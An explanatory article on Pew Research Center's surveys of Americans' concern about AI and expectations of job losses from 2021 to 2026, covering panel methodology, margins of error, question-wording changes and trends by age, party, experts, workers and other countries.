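# Public Opinion on AI and Jobs: Pew's Surveys Since 2021 and the Effect of Question Wording

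## How Pew asks Americans about AI

Much of the evidence on how Americans feel about the spread of artificial intelligence (AI), and what they expect it to do to jobs in the country and to their own work, comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization that takes no policy positions. Pew has asked national samples two questions about AI over several years. The concern question, first asked in November 2021, is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. The jobs question, first asked in August 2024, is whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the U.S. over the next 20 years. By June 2026 Pew had asked the concern question six times and the jobs question twice.

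### The American Trends Panel

Both questions go to members of the American Trends Panel, about 10,000 adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly for a small payment each time. Pew created the panel in 2014. Its manager, Dorene Asare-Marfo, told Gramlich (2024) in *What is the American Trends Panel, and how has it changed?* that pollsters used to draw a fresh sample for every survey, but this became harder to sustain as response rates fell. With a panel, pollsters do most of the work of finding and recruiting people only once.

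People cannot volunteer for the panel Pew Research Center uses for its surveys. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel*, the first members joined at the end of a national telephone survey that dialed random numbers, and since 2018 Pew has recruited by mail, writing to a random sample of homes on the U.S. Postal Service's list of residential addresses. The adult in the household with the next birthday fills in a first survey and is then invited to join. Choosing by birthday keeps the selection random within the household, because otherwise the person keenest to take part would answer.

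Many cheaper polls are "opt-in", meaning anyone who sees the advertisement can sign up. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's methods, compares how much someone could earn from opt-in polls and from Pew's panel. Someone running five AI bots on separate fake accounts, each taking 200 opt-in surveys a day at a dollar apiece, could collect $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and could make about $22. Kennedy adds that opt-in polls have produced wrong figures especially for young adults, which matters here because the views of adults under 30 on AI have lately drawn the most attention.

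A wave is one round of interviews with a panel. Pew sends out one or two surveys in a typical month and often invites only part of the panel. Wave 195, the latest to include both AI questions, ran from June 22 to 28, 2026. Pew invited 4,069 panelists and 3,488 answered, a response rate of 86%.

That 86% rate covers only people who had already joined. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) also reports the earlier losses. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, and 40% of the joiners were still active when Wave 195 began. Multiplying all four rates gives an overall response rate of about 3%. A rate that low does not make a poll wrong, but its accuracy depends on how well the people who answered represent everyone who didn't.

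Pew weights its survey answers, so some people's answers count more toward the total than others'. Each panelist starts with a weight that reflects their chance of being recruited. Pew then adjusts the weights until the panel matches the adult population on a list of characteristics. It repeats this for the people who answered a particular wave and trims the most extreme weights at both ends. In June 2026, for example, Pew invited every non-Hispanic Asian panelist to have enough of them to report on separately, then weighted their answers down to match their share of the population.

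Pew weights its samples by characteristics that include age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, region, religion, party, volunteering, how often people use the internet, and whether and how they voted in 2024. It does not weight by AI use or opinions about AI. If people who are wary of AI were less willing to join a panel than others with the same characteristics, weighting would not correct for that.

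Taking surveys repeatedly may also change the people on a panel, an effect pollsters call panel conditioning. For example, someone who answers questions about AI every year may start to notice AI in the news. Pew looked for this effect in 2021 and, as Gramlich reports, found no sign that it distorted estimates of news consumption, partisanship or voting, though joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. Those subjects are older and more familiar than AI, so the finding may not fully apply to questions about AI.

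Pew has also changed how it conducts interviews. From October 2016 to June 2024 every panelist answered online, and Pew gave a tablet and a data plan to those who had no internet at home. The tablets reached offline Americans less well than Pew had hoped, so in 2024 it began to offer telephone interviews as well. The survey firm SSRS also took over the panel from Ipsos that year. Pew asked the concern question in three waves before it added telephone interviews (2021, 2022 and 2023) and in three waves after. Both waves of the jobs question came after.

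Pew's move of most of its polling from phone to web, roughly between 2014 and 2020, disturbed some long-running trends. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* singles out sensitive topics and questions where people on the phone could volunteer an answer such as "neither" or "don't know." The newer change is much smaller. According to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 215 of the 5,410 people in the August 2024 wave answered by phone, and in June 2026 it was 126 of 3,488, both about 4% before weighting. Even if the phone group had been 25 points more concerned than the web group, the national figure would have shifted by only about one point.

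### Margin of error

A poll of 3,488 people will differ somewhat, by chance, from a poll of every adult. The margin of error describes how large that difference is likely to get. Pollsters normally state it at 95% confidence, meaning that if Pew ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. With 3,488 people, that maximum is 1.7 percentage points. Pew reports 1.8 points for the June 2026 wave because weighting makes estimates somewhat less precise.

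This figure applies to one percentage from the whole sample. Smaller groups have wider margins. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a poll of 1,067 people with a margin of 3 points overall and 8 points for a subgroup of 160. In the June 2026 wave, the margin was 2.5 points for the 1,919 people who use AI chatbots and 2.8 for the 1,568 who don't. Pew's published table has no margins for age groups, so a reader who wants to judge a change among adults under 30 has to estimate the margin or get it from Pew, which supplies such margins on request.

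The change between two polls also has a wider margin of error than either poll alone, because both carry error. The August 2024 wave had a margin of 1.6 points and the June 2026 wave 1.8. If the samples were independent, the margin for the change in a percentage between them would be √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points. This is an approximation because some panelists may have answered both. A two-point change between waves could therefore easily be chance. Several waves that move in the same direction are better evidence of a real change than any one pair.

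The margin of error covers only chance variation in who took part. Pew Research Center's *Understanding error bars in charts* notes that people may also read the same question in different ways, which is a source of error that pollsters usually cannot calculate. For a subject as loosely defined as AI, that could easily be the larger source of error.

### The text of the two questions

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026), the questionnaire for Wave 195, contains the current wording of the concern question. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" one of three things: "more excited than concerned," "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited."

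For the jobs question, Pew asks people to think about "the U.S. over the next 20 years" and say what they think AI "will lead to." The choices are "more jobs," "fewer jobs," "will not make much difference" and "not sure," with the last set slightly apart on the screen.

In both questions, Pew rotates the first two answers, so some people see the hopeful one first and others see the gloomy one first. People who fill in a survey themselves tend to choose answers near the top of a list, while people who listen to an interviewer tend to choose the ones they heard last. Rotation spreads that bias evenly over the two opposed answers, but it doesn't correct the bias for "equally concerned and excited," which always comes last.

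Pew offers a "not sure" answer because many people have given AI little thought. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the share who pick it reaches the high teens or low 20s on some AI questions. The concern question has no such answer. People with no view must choose one of the three feelings or skip the question, though on the phone they can say "don't know" unprompted. In June 2026, only 1% gave no answer. The "equally" group therefore probably includes both people who are torn and people who have no strong feeling and chose the middle answer.

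The phone version differs slightly. Interviewers say "artificial intelligence" without the abbreviation, and they end the jobs question with "Or are you not sure?"

Readers can check all this in the topline, the document in which a pollster publishes the exact wording of its questions and the overall results alongside those from earlier waves. In the topline for Wave 195, also titled *Attitudes about AI* (2026), Pew notes the online-only years and, in a footnote, the one time it worded the concern question differently. Question order also matters, because an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one. In June 2026 Pew asked the concern question before the jobs question, so the jobs question could not have prompted people to think about unemployment when they said how they felt. Pew asked at least one other question between the two that does not appear in the published documents.

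### Mood, national expectation and personal expectation

A poll on AI and jobs may measure how people feel, what they expect for the country, or what they expect for themselves. News reports often treat these as the same, although people answer questions about them differently.

The concern question asks about people's general feeling toward AI and does not mention jobs or any other particular effect. Job loss was among the top reasons that concerned Americans gave in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). In a later survey, Pew asked people who rated the risks of AI to society as high to explain why in their own words. According to the figures in the 80,000 Hours interview, 27% of them wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships and 9% about job loss. The two surveys used different questions, so the results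 don't show that job worries faded in between. They do show that a person can be "more concerned than excited" without having employment in mind.

The jobs question measures what people expect to happen to jobs nationally, not how they feel about AI. Someone may expect fewer jobs and welcome that, or expect no change in employment and still dread AI's effect on their children's schooling.

In October 2024, Lin and Parker (2025), in *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*, asked 5,273 employed adults about AI in the workplace, including how they expected it to affect their own job opportunities. Some 52% felt worried about its future use, but only 32% of the same workers thought it would mean fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run. Neither figure is directly comparable with answers to the jobs question, because Lin and Parker surveyed only workers and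 set no 20-year limit. They also did not put these questions to the 17% who had not heard of AI in the workplace, though they kept them in the base for the percentages.

People also tend to expect AI to affect other workers more than themselves. In *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), 62% of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general over the next 20 years, and 28% expected one on themselves. A "major impact" could be good or bad, so these figures don't measure expected job loss. But Yam says that in Pew's earlier work, people were also more likely to think AI would take jobs in other professions than in their own.

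The gap between personal and national expectations can also run the other way. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study of workers in several countries, separately scores the threat people see to their own job and industry and the threat they see to the country. In Denmark and especially in India, active use of AI at work was associated with a personal score 0.28 standard deviations higher and a societal score 0.17 lower (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average). The societal score also includes views on the economy and national politics, so the contrast is less clear. Still, workers' expectations for the country are a poor guide to what they expect for themselves.

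### Three reasons a percentage can move

The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026. This 15-point increase is far more than chance would produce in polls of this size.

Some people who had felt torn or hopeful about AI may have come to worry. But Pew also changed the question. In 2021 it began with a short definition of AI computer programs, which Pew later dropped. People may also now think of something different when they hear "AI". Yam told 80,000 Hours that, more often than not, Pew leaves people to decide what a question means. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology they think of first when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and 8% named robots or science fiction. Pew had never asked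 this before, so we don't know how many people were picturing a robot in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Someone who has always liked the idea of robots and disliked the idea of chatbots could have gone from "more excited" to "more concerned" without changing their mind about either.

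## Concern about AI from 2021 to 2026, by age

Nearly all of the 15-point rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The table gives the percentage of adults who chose each answer to the concern question, from Pew Research Center's June 2026 topline, and the number who took part in each of the six waves.

| Wave | Adults | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
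| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 | 37 | 45 | 18 | under 0.5 |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 11,004 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 1 |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 11,201 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 2 |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 1 |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 1 |

Concern barely changed in the 13 months before that increase, and in the three years since it has stayed between 50% and 52%. The increase was 14 points, while chance alone would rarely shift the figure by more than 2, since Pew surveyed about 11,000 people each time. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It*, a Pew researcher called a change of that size in eight months "a notable shift in public opinion."

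On balance, most of the newly concerned came from the "equally concerned and excited" group, which shrank by 10 points over those eight months, while the "more excited" group shrank by 5. These are net changes, so they don't show whether many people went straight from excited to concerned or whether they moved into the middle group as others left it for the concerned one. The "more excited" share halved over the whole period, from 18% to 9%, and most of that fall also came before the end of summer 2023.

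### What the timing can prove

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Pew's December wave began 12 days later. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119* (2023), 66% of the half of the sample asked about AI that writes news articles had still heard nothing about it, as had 55% of the half asked about AI that makes pictures from typed keywords. The 38% who were more concerned in December 2022 is therefore close to a reading from before ChatGPT, while the 52% was measured eight months after its release.

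The dates fit the idea that ChatGPT set off the rise. Whatever caused the jump had happened by early August 2023, so it can't have been the layoffs that companies blamed on AI in later years.

But the timing doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the change. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in the same months. An open letter also asked AI companies to pause the training of more powerful systems, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Someone who became worried in May 2023 may have tried ChatGPT, read about the letter, or done neither. Pew polled in December and next in August, so its data can't separate these causes or show in which month opinion changed. That would take polls every few weeks, or a comparison between similar people who had and had not come across chatbots.

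Concern probably rose more because of what people were hearing about AI in early 2023 than because of how much they heard. Pew's awareness question allows a partial check of this. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173*, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33%, 40% and 47% in the next three waves. Concern jumped with the first of these increases but held steady through the next two, which were the same size. A Monmouth University Poll taken after ChatGPT came out also found that awareness of AI had grown over a decade while opinion about its potential impact was largely unchanged, with a few exceptions. Monmouth asked different questions, so its result doesn't contradict the jump in Pew's surveys.

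### Young adults and people in their fifties

The national figure has hardly moved since 2023, but the age groups that make it up have. These are the shares of each age group who were more concerned than excited, in percent, from Pew Research Center:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
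| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

In 2023 concern rose in every age group, by 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49 and 16 in each of the two older groups. The oldest adults were still the most concerned and the youngest the least.

After that, the trends differed by age. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI fell to 39% in August 2024, then rose to 55% in June 2026, a majority for the first time. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share fell in every wave, from 59% to 47%, and they are now the least concerned age group. Their share was 17 points higher than that of adults under 30 in 2023 and is now 8 points lower.

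These two movements almost cancel out in the national figure, which was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Under-30s are about a fifth of U.S. adults, so their 13-point rise since 2023 adds about 2.6 points to the total. People aged 50 to 64 are a little under a quarter, so their 12-point fall subtracts about 2.8. Concern changed by 3 points or less among people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over.

People move in and out of each age group as they get older, but this turnover is unlikely to explain the changes in concern. By 2026, people aged 27 to 29 in 2023 had left the youngest group and people who had been 15 to 17 had joined it, replacing about a quarter of its members. For turnover alone to raise concern by 13 points, the newcomers would have to be 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced. In the 50-to-64 group, where about a fifth of the members changed, the gap would have to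 be 60 points. So either many people changed their minds or Pew happened to reach different kinds of people in each wave.

The shares who were more excited than concerned, again in percent, help to show where people went:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 25 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| 2022 | 19 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| 2023 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| 2024 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
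| 2025 | 14 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 2026 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

Young adults used to be the most hopeful age group about AI. In 2021, a quarter of them were more excited than concerned, and 31% were more concerned than excited. By 2026, the concerned outnumbered the excited five to one. The concerned share has risen 16 points since August 2024, while the excited share and the share who feel equally concerned and excited have each fallen 8 points.

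Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were "more concerned" fell between 2023 and 2026. Nearly all of the drop went to the middle answer, since excitement only rose from 7% to 8%.

The margin of error for a single age group is wider than the 1.8 points for the whole June 2026 wave. Pew describes under-30s (55%) as now level with adults aged 30 to 49 (51%) and those 65 and over (59%), so differences of a few points are not a sound basis for ranking the groups. A 16-point rise over two consecutive intervals between waves is much harder to put down to chance. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 has had smaller drops of 3, 4 and then 5 points, but it has fallen three times in a row.

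The fall is also odd, because there is no obvious reason why a 58-year-old would have grown calmer about AI while a 45-year-old and a 70-year-old did not. Pew's article about the 2026 results concentrates on the young and does not explain the fall. Another survey wave with the same result would make it easier to believe.

### Republicans and Democrats

The trend by party was similar. In the first wave, in 2021, concern was higher among Republicans (45%) than Democrats (31%), according to Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.) By 2023, concern had risen by about the same amount in both parties, to about 59% among Republicans and 46% among Democrats.

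By June 2025, the gap in concern between Republicans and Democrats had closed, with Republicans at 50% and Democrats at 51% (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Republican concern had fallen 9 points in two years, while Democratic concern had risen 5. About one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned.

The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between those two readings, and people often feel better about the direction of the country when their own party is in charge. Anderson and Bishop also report a separate March 2025 survey that would be consistent with this explanation, in which 54% of Republicans trusted the U.S. to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew's August 2024 survey, conducted under President Biden, could test the idea. If Republican concern had already fallen by then,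 the change of president can't have caused the fall. Anderson and Bishop's article gives party figures for 2021, 2023 and 2025 but not for 2024.

Republicans are older on average than Democrats, so the fall in concern among Republicans and the fall among people aged 50 to 64 may partly come from the same people. Pew's releases report age and party separately, and checking this would require results broken down by both together.

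### What people read just before the question

Pew has twice changed what people read before they answer the concern question, and each change weakens a different comparison.

In November 2021, Pew Research Center included a definition of AI in its question. It told people that artificial intelligence computer programs are "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do," such as recognizing speech and pictures, and then asked how they felt about the increased use of such "computer programs" in daily life (*American Trends Panel Wave 99*, 2022).

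In December 2022 Pew removed the words "computer programs" and moved the definition into a preamble to the previous question, which asked how much people had heard or read about AI, so people still read the definition shortly before the concern question. The same preamble and awareness question came before the concern question in the next three waves. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* and *American Trends Panel Wave 152* confirm this for 2023 and 2024.

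Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, from February 2026, includes the awareness question but no longer has the preamble defining AI. In June 2026 Pew also dropped the awareness question and opened the survey with the concern question.

| Wave | Where the definition of AI appeared | What came just before the concern question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | Inside the concern question | Whether technology (half the sample) or science (the other half) has been good or bad for society |
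| December 2022 to June 2025 (four waves) | Before the previous question | How much people had heard or read about AI |
| June 2026 | Nowhere | Nothing; the concern question came first |

The definition could make people more or less concerned. Recognizing speech or pictures is a tame example of AI, and people who have just read it may feel calmer than people left to think of that week's news. But a machine that learns "tasks that humans typically do" sounds like one that takes people's work.

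The first wording change makes the 2021 results harder to compare with later waves. The share of people more concerned than excited was almost the same before and after it, at 37% and 38%, though the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 15%. The new wording may have made little difference, or it may have cancelled out a real change in opinion. In 2021, Pew had also just asked each respondent whether either technology or science had been mostly positive or mostly negative for society. For technology, 48% said mostly positive and 11% mostly negative, and for science, 65% and 7%. People who have just praised science may answer the next question more favorably. Pew assigned the two questions at random, so the raw data could at least show whether people asked about science were less concerned about AI than people asked about technology.

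The jump from 38% to 52% comes from the best comparison in the series. In both waves, Pew used the same concern question, preamble and awareness question, and interviewed a very large sample entirely online. Earlier questions in the December 2022 survey may have differed, though. A Pew Research Center topline for that wave notes that other questions came before the AI ones, and these seem to have included items on whether people like taking risks and enjoy new technology. The same survey had a block on AI in hiring and at work, printed in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 119 Internet & Science Topline* (2023), which began by telling people that some employers use AI "to do jobs humans used to do." Pew doesn't say whether this block came before or after the concern question. If it came before, it probably raised concern in December, which would mean the true rise by the following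 summer was larger than 14 points.

The second wording change matters most for comparing age groups because it came between June 2025 and June 2026, when under-30s overtook people aged 50 to 64 in concern about AI. Concern rose 8 points among under-30s that year and fell 5 points among the older group. A wording change that affected everyone equally couldn't have moved the two groups in opposite directions, but this one could have affected them differently. Without a definition, people rely on their own idea of AI, which may differ between a 22-year-old student and a 60-year-old office manager.

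Pew could have settled this by showing the old preamble to a random half of the June 2026 sample, but everyone got the same version of the concern question. Pew already divides its panelists into random halves. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a questionnaire on AI and health from the same wave, includes questions that only one half received.

The gap in concern between younger and older adults narrowed before Pew changed the question format in June 2026. Between August 2024 and June 2025, Pew kept the same preamble, awareness question, survey firm and mix of online and telephone interviews. Over that period, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 47%, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 52%. The difference between the two groups shrank from 17 points to 5. However, the claim that a majority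 of under-30s are now more concerned than excited depends on the June 2026 survey, which used the new format.

### The reasons people gave in 2021

In November 2021 Pew also asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to write down their main reason. Its researchers sorted the answers into categories, apparently counting some under more than one. Loss of human jobs came first at 19%, followed by surveillance, hacking and digital privacy at 16% and a lack of human connection or human qualities at 12%. Some 8% thought AI would become too powerful and outsmart people, another 8% worried about people misusing it, 7% thought people would rely on it too much and 6% mentioned mistakes. A fifth wrote nothing.

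Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* quotes a woman in her 70s who thought AI would eventually eliminate jobs and asked, "what will those people do to survive in life?"

The 19% who cited job loss are a share of the 37% of adults who were more concerned than excited, so only about 7% of all adults gave it as their main reason for concern. Pew did not ask this question of the 45% who felt equally concerned and excited, and many of them must have had worries too. An open question about the main reason also misses people who worry about job loss but mention something else. In the same survey, Pew asked half the sample what would happen if driverless cars became widespread, and 83% thought that many people who drive for a living would definitely or probably lose their jobs.

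When Pew asked in 2021 about AI that could perform repetitive workplace tasks, 46% of people were excited and 26% were concerned. Among those with a high school education or less, 36% were concerned, compared with 12% of those with postgraduate degrees. The education gap was smaller on the general concern question, at 40% of people without a bachelor's degree and 32% of those with one.

The definition may have helped put jobs at the top of the list, because people read about programs that learn human tasks just before they were asked for their reasons. Something similar may have happened in June 2025, when people who rated AI's risks as high wrote about the erosion of human abilities and relationships far more often than about job loss. Shortly before, Pew had asked everyone how concerned they were that AI would make people less able to do things on their own.

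For the same reason, it isn't clear how much of the recent rise in concern among adults under 30 is about work. The share of them who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs grew over the same two years, and Pew's article on the 2026 results presents the two findings together. It also says that young adults largely expect AI to make connection and creativity harder to come by, and that they are as likely to say chatbots hurt their own creativity as help it. Pew hasn't released any question since 2021 that asks people who are more concerned than excited to explain why in their own words.

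## What Pew finds when it asks about jobs

Seven in ten American adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Pew used the same wording and answer choices in both waves of the jobs question. These are the results in percent, from Pew Research Center's topline:

| Answer | August 2024 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer jobs | 64 | 71 |
| Will not make much difference | 14 | 10 |
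| More jobs | 5 | 5 |
| Not sure | 16 | 14 |
| No answer | under 0.5 | 1 |

The 7-point rise is about three times the margin of error for a change between these two waves, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share expecting more jobs was as small in 2026 as in 2024, while the share expecting little difference fell 4 points and the share who were unsure fell 2. Excluding people who were unsure or gave no answer, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 77% to 83%.

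Two surveys can't show when opinion changed, or whether it was already changing before August 2024. Between the two, Pew also dropped its definition of AI, which mentioned tasks humans typically do. If that wording made people think of machines replacing workers, it raised the 2024 figure, and the real increase was larger than 7 points.

The jobs question also doesn't measure how many jobs people expect to be lost. Someone who expects the country to have 1% fewer jobs in 2046 gives the same answer as someone who expects it to have half as many. The 71% is the share of people who expect job losses, and it could keep rising even if the typical person came to expect smaller losses.

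### The jobs question by age

Adults under 30 moved the most. Pew Research Center gives these percentages expecting fewer jobs:

| Age | August 2024 | June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 | +5 |

In 2024, people aged 50 to 64 were the most likely to expect job losses, 8 points ahead of the youngest adults. By 2026, the three age groups under 65 were equally likely to expect them. Adults under 50 make up a little over half of the total and account for roughly 5 of the 7 points in the national rise.

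If under-30s made up a fifth of the respondents in each wave, the margin of error for a change in their figure would be a little over 4 points, or somewhat more after weighting. Their 12-point rise is well outside that margin. The 3-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 is within it, and the 5-point rise among the oldest group is borderline.

The age groups rank differently on concern about AI than on expected job losses. People aged 50 to 64 seem to have become less concerned about AI between 2024 and 2026, but no more hopeful about employment. People aged 65 and over are the most concerned group but the least likely to expect job losses. Most of them no longer work, so their concern may have little to do with work.

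The shares of under-30s who expect fewer jobs and who are more concerned than excited about AI both rose, though not necessarily among the same people. Pew asked all respondents both questions in June 2026, so its raw data could show how far these groups overlap, but the published results report the two questions separately.

### What AI experts expect

Between August and October 2024, Pew also put the jobs question to 1,013 U.S.-based AI experts. It found them mainly among authors and presenters at recent AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. Another 33% of the experts expected little difference, and 19% expected more jobs, compared with 5% of the public.

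The gap was wider on a related question about how AI will affect the way people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Among experts, 73% expected a positive impact, compared with 23% of the public. So the public is pessimistic about both the number of jobs and what work will be like.

If 73% of the experts expected AI to improve how people work and 39% expected fewer jobs, at least 12% must have expected both. These expectations are compatible because a tool that lets one accountant do the work of three could make that accountant's job more pleasant and put the other two out of work.

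There is no complete list of AI experts to draw a random sample from, so these figures describe the people who replied and perhaps others like them. They know about AI but aren't necessarily experts on labor markets, and many of them earn their living from AI. Their answers are also two years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2024, so the same people might answer very differently today.

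ISCA, a Singapore accountants' body, reports that 73% of American "tech practitioners" expect AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, and credits the figure to a 2026 survey by HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI. However, the number and wording match Pew's expert result so closely that it is probably the same figure, republished. If so, it isn't evidence that expert opinion held steady from 2024 to 2026.

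### What workers expect for themselves

In October 2024, two months after Pew first asked the jobs question, Lin and Parker found that 52% of workers were worried about future AI use at work. Meanwhile, 36% felt hopeful (Pew Research Center, 2025), and fewer than a third felt excited. Workers could report more than one feeling, and some were both worried and hopeful.

About a third of workers (32%) expected fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run, and 6% expected more (Daily Herald, *American workers are skeptical AI will help them on the job*, 2025). The other 62% expected little difference, weren't sure, or belonged to the 17% whom Lin and Parker did not ask. Leaving out those 17% raises the share expecting fewer opportunities from 32% to 39%, still 25 points below the 64% of all adults who had just told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs in the country.

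This comparison is between two surveys with different respondents and different questions. On two other occasions, Pew asked the same people about others and about themselves in matching terms. In the December 2022 survey on AI at work, Rainie and colleagues asked how large an impact people expected AI to have over the next 20 years. In February 2026, Pew asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, first for society and then for the respondents themselves (*Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative than positive*). The table shows all three comparisons.

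| When | Who answered | About the country or other people | About themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 11,004 adults | 62% expected a major impact on workers in general | 28% expected a major impact |
| August and October 2024 | 5,410 adults, then 5,273 workers | 64% expected fewer jobs in the U.S. | 32% expected fewer job opportunities |
| February 2026 | U.S. adults | 40% expected a negative impact on society | 31% expected a negative impact |

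The gap shrinks from 34 points in the first row to 9 in the last, but that doesn't mean it is closing, because the first question is about the size of AI's effect on work and the last is about whether its effects in general will be good or bad. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that in February 2026 people were also more likely to expect AI to be good for themselves (23%) than for society (16%). About 45% chose neither a positive nor a negative answer on each of these two questions.

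### Why people expect worse for the country than for themselves

Some of this gap would exist even if everyone's forecast were correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who told Pew there would be fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine workers in ten who expected to keep theirs. The 2022 answers are compatible for the same reason. If AI had a major impact on 28% of people, most of us would call that a major impact on workers in general.

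People may also be too optimistic about themselves. Psychologists have long found that people tend to rate bad events, such as illness or divorce, as less likely to happen to them than to others like them. The February 2026 answers fit this pattern, and because that question was not limited to work, people's knowledge of their own jobs can't fully explain the gap. But realistic people could give the same answers, since a person can believe that AI will damage elections or schools without expecting much harm to their own life.

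Pollsters could tell the two apart by asking each worker to estimate their own chance of losing their job to AI and the share of all workers who will lose theirs. Because a representative sample stands for all workers, the two averages should be about the same. If workers put their own risk at 10% on average and the national loss at 30%, they would have to be too hopeful about themselves, too gloomy about everyone else, or both. Pew doesn't ask for numbers like these in any of the questions in the table.

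A second explanation is that people know their own jobs better than other people's. A nurse knows how much of a shift is spent lifting, calming and persuading patients, but may have only a vague idea of what a paralegal does all day. If this is right, people's answers about their own jobs are better informed, and the national figure is too high because people don't know what other jobs involve.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI brings people's views of the threat to their own work and to the country closer together. Few workers in October 2024 could have seen how well AI could do their job, since about 80% generally didn't use it at work, according to the Daily Herald. *What is Work For?* found that Danish and Indian workers who used AI saw more threat to their own work and less to the country than those who didn't, as we would expect if experience teaches people what AI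 can and can't do. But this is only an association. People are most likely to use AI in jobs it can do easily, and those workers may have felt threatened before they started using it.

Workers can also know a job well without knowing whether their employer will keep it. longform.social's *Workers, bosses, disagree on whether AI will create jobs* (2026) summarizes a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, published by the U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research. Senior executives expected AI to lead to job cuts over the next three years, while workers expected it to raise employment. More than 80% of the executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity in the previous three years, so most were predicting a change they had not yet seen, and they may be wrong. But executives decide on hiring, and if they are right, some of the workers who feel safe are mistaken.

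News coverage could also produce the gap. People learn about their own job by doing it, but they learn about the national job market mostly from the media, which cover layoffs far more than companies that keep their staff. The rise from 64% to 71% would be consistent with this, because it came during two years of heavy reporting on AI and work.

If coverage were the main cause, national expectations should have risen more than personal ones over those years. Lin and Parker's figures cover only October 2024, so they can't be used to check this. The simplest version of the idea, that more news means more worry, fits badly with the years after 2023, when awareness of AI kept growing but concern did not.

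The Daily Herald points out that Pew didn't ask workers why they answered as they did, so the explanations aren't settled. The arithmetic certainly accounts for part of the gap. Optimism about oneself is the most likely additional cause, because it would apply to life in general as well as to work, and the 2026 answers cover both.

### The jobs question in 37 countries

Many people outside the United States also expect AI to cause job losses. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published on September 17, reports Pew's first results on the subject from 37 countries. Australia and South Korea had the highest shares of adults expecting fewer jobs, at 76% each. The U.S. came third at 71% (TechSpot, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*, 2026).

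The expectation that AI will eliminate jobs is more common in high-income than in middle-income countries (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). Income is far from the only factor, though. In Hungary, which the World Bank classes as high-income, only about half of adults expect AI to eliminate jobs (Horváth, 2026, *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*). In Nigeria, opinion was evenly split.

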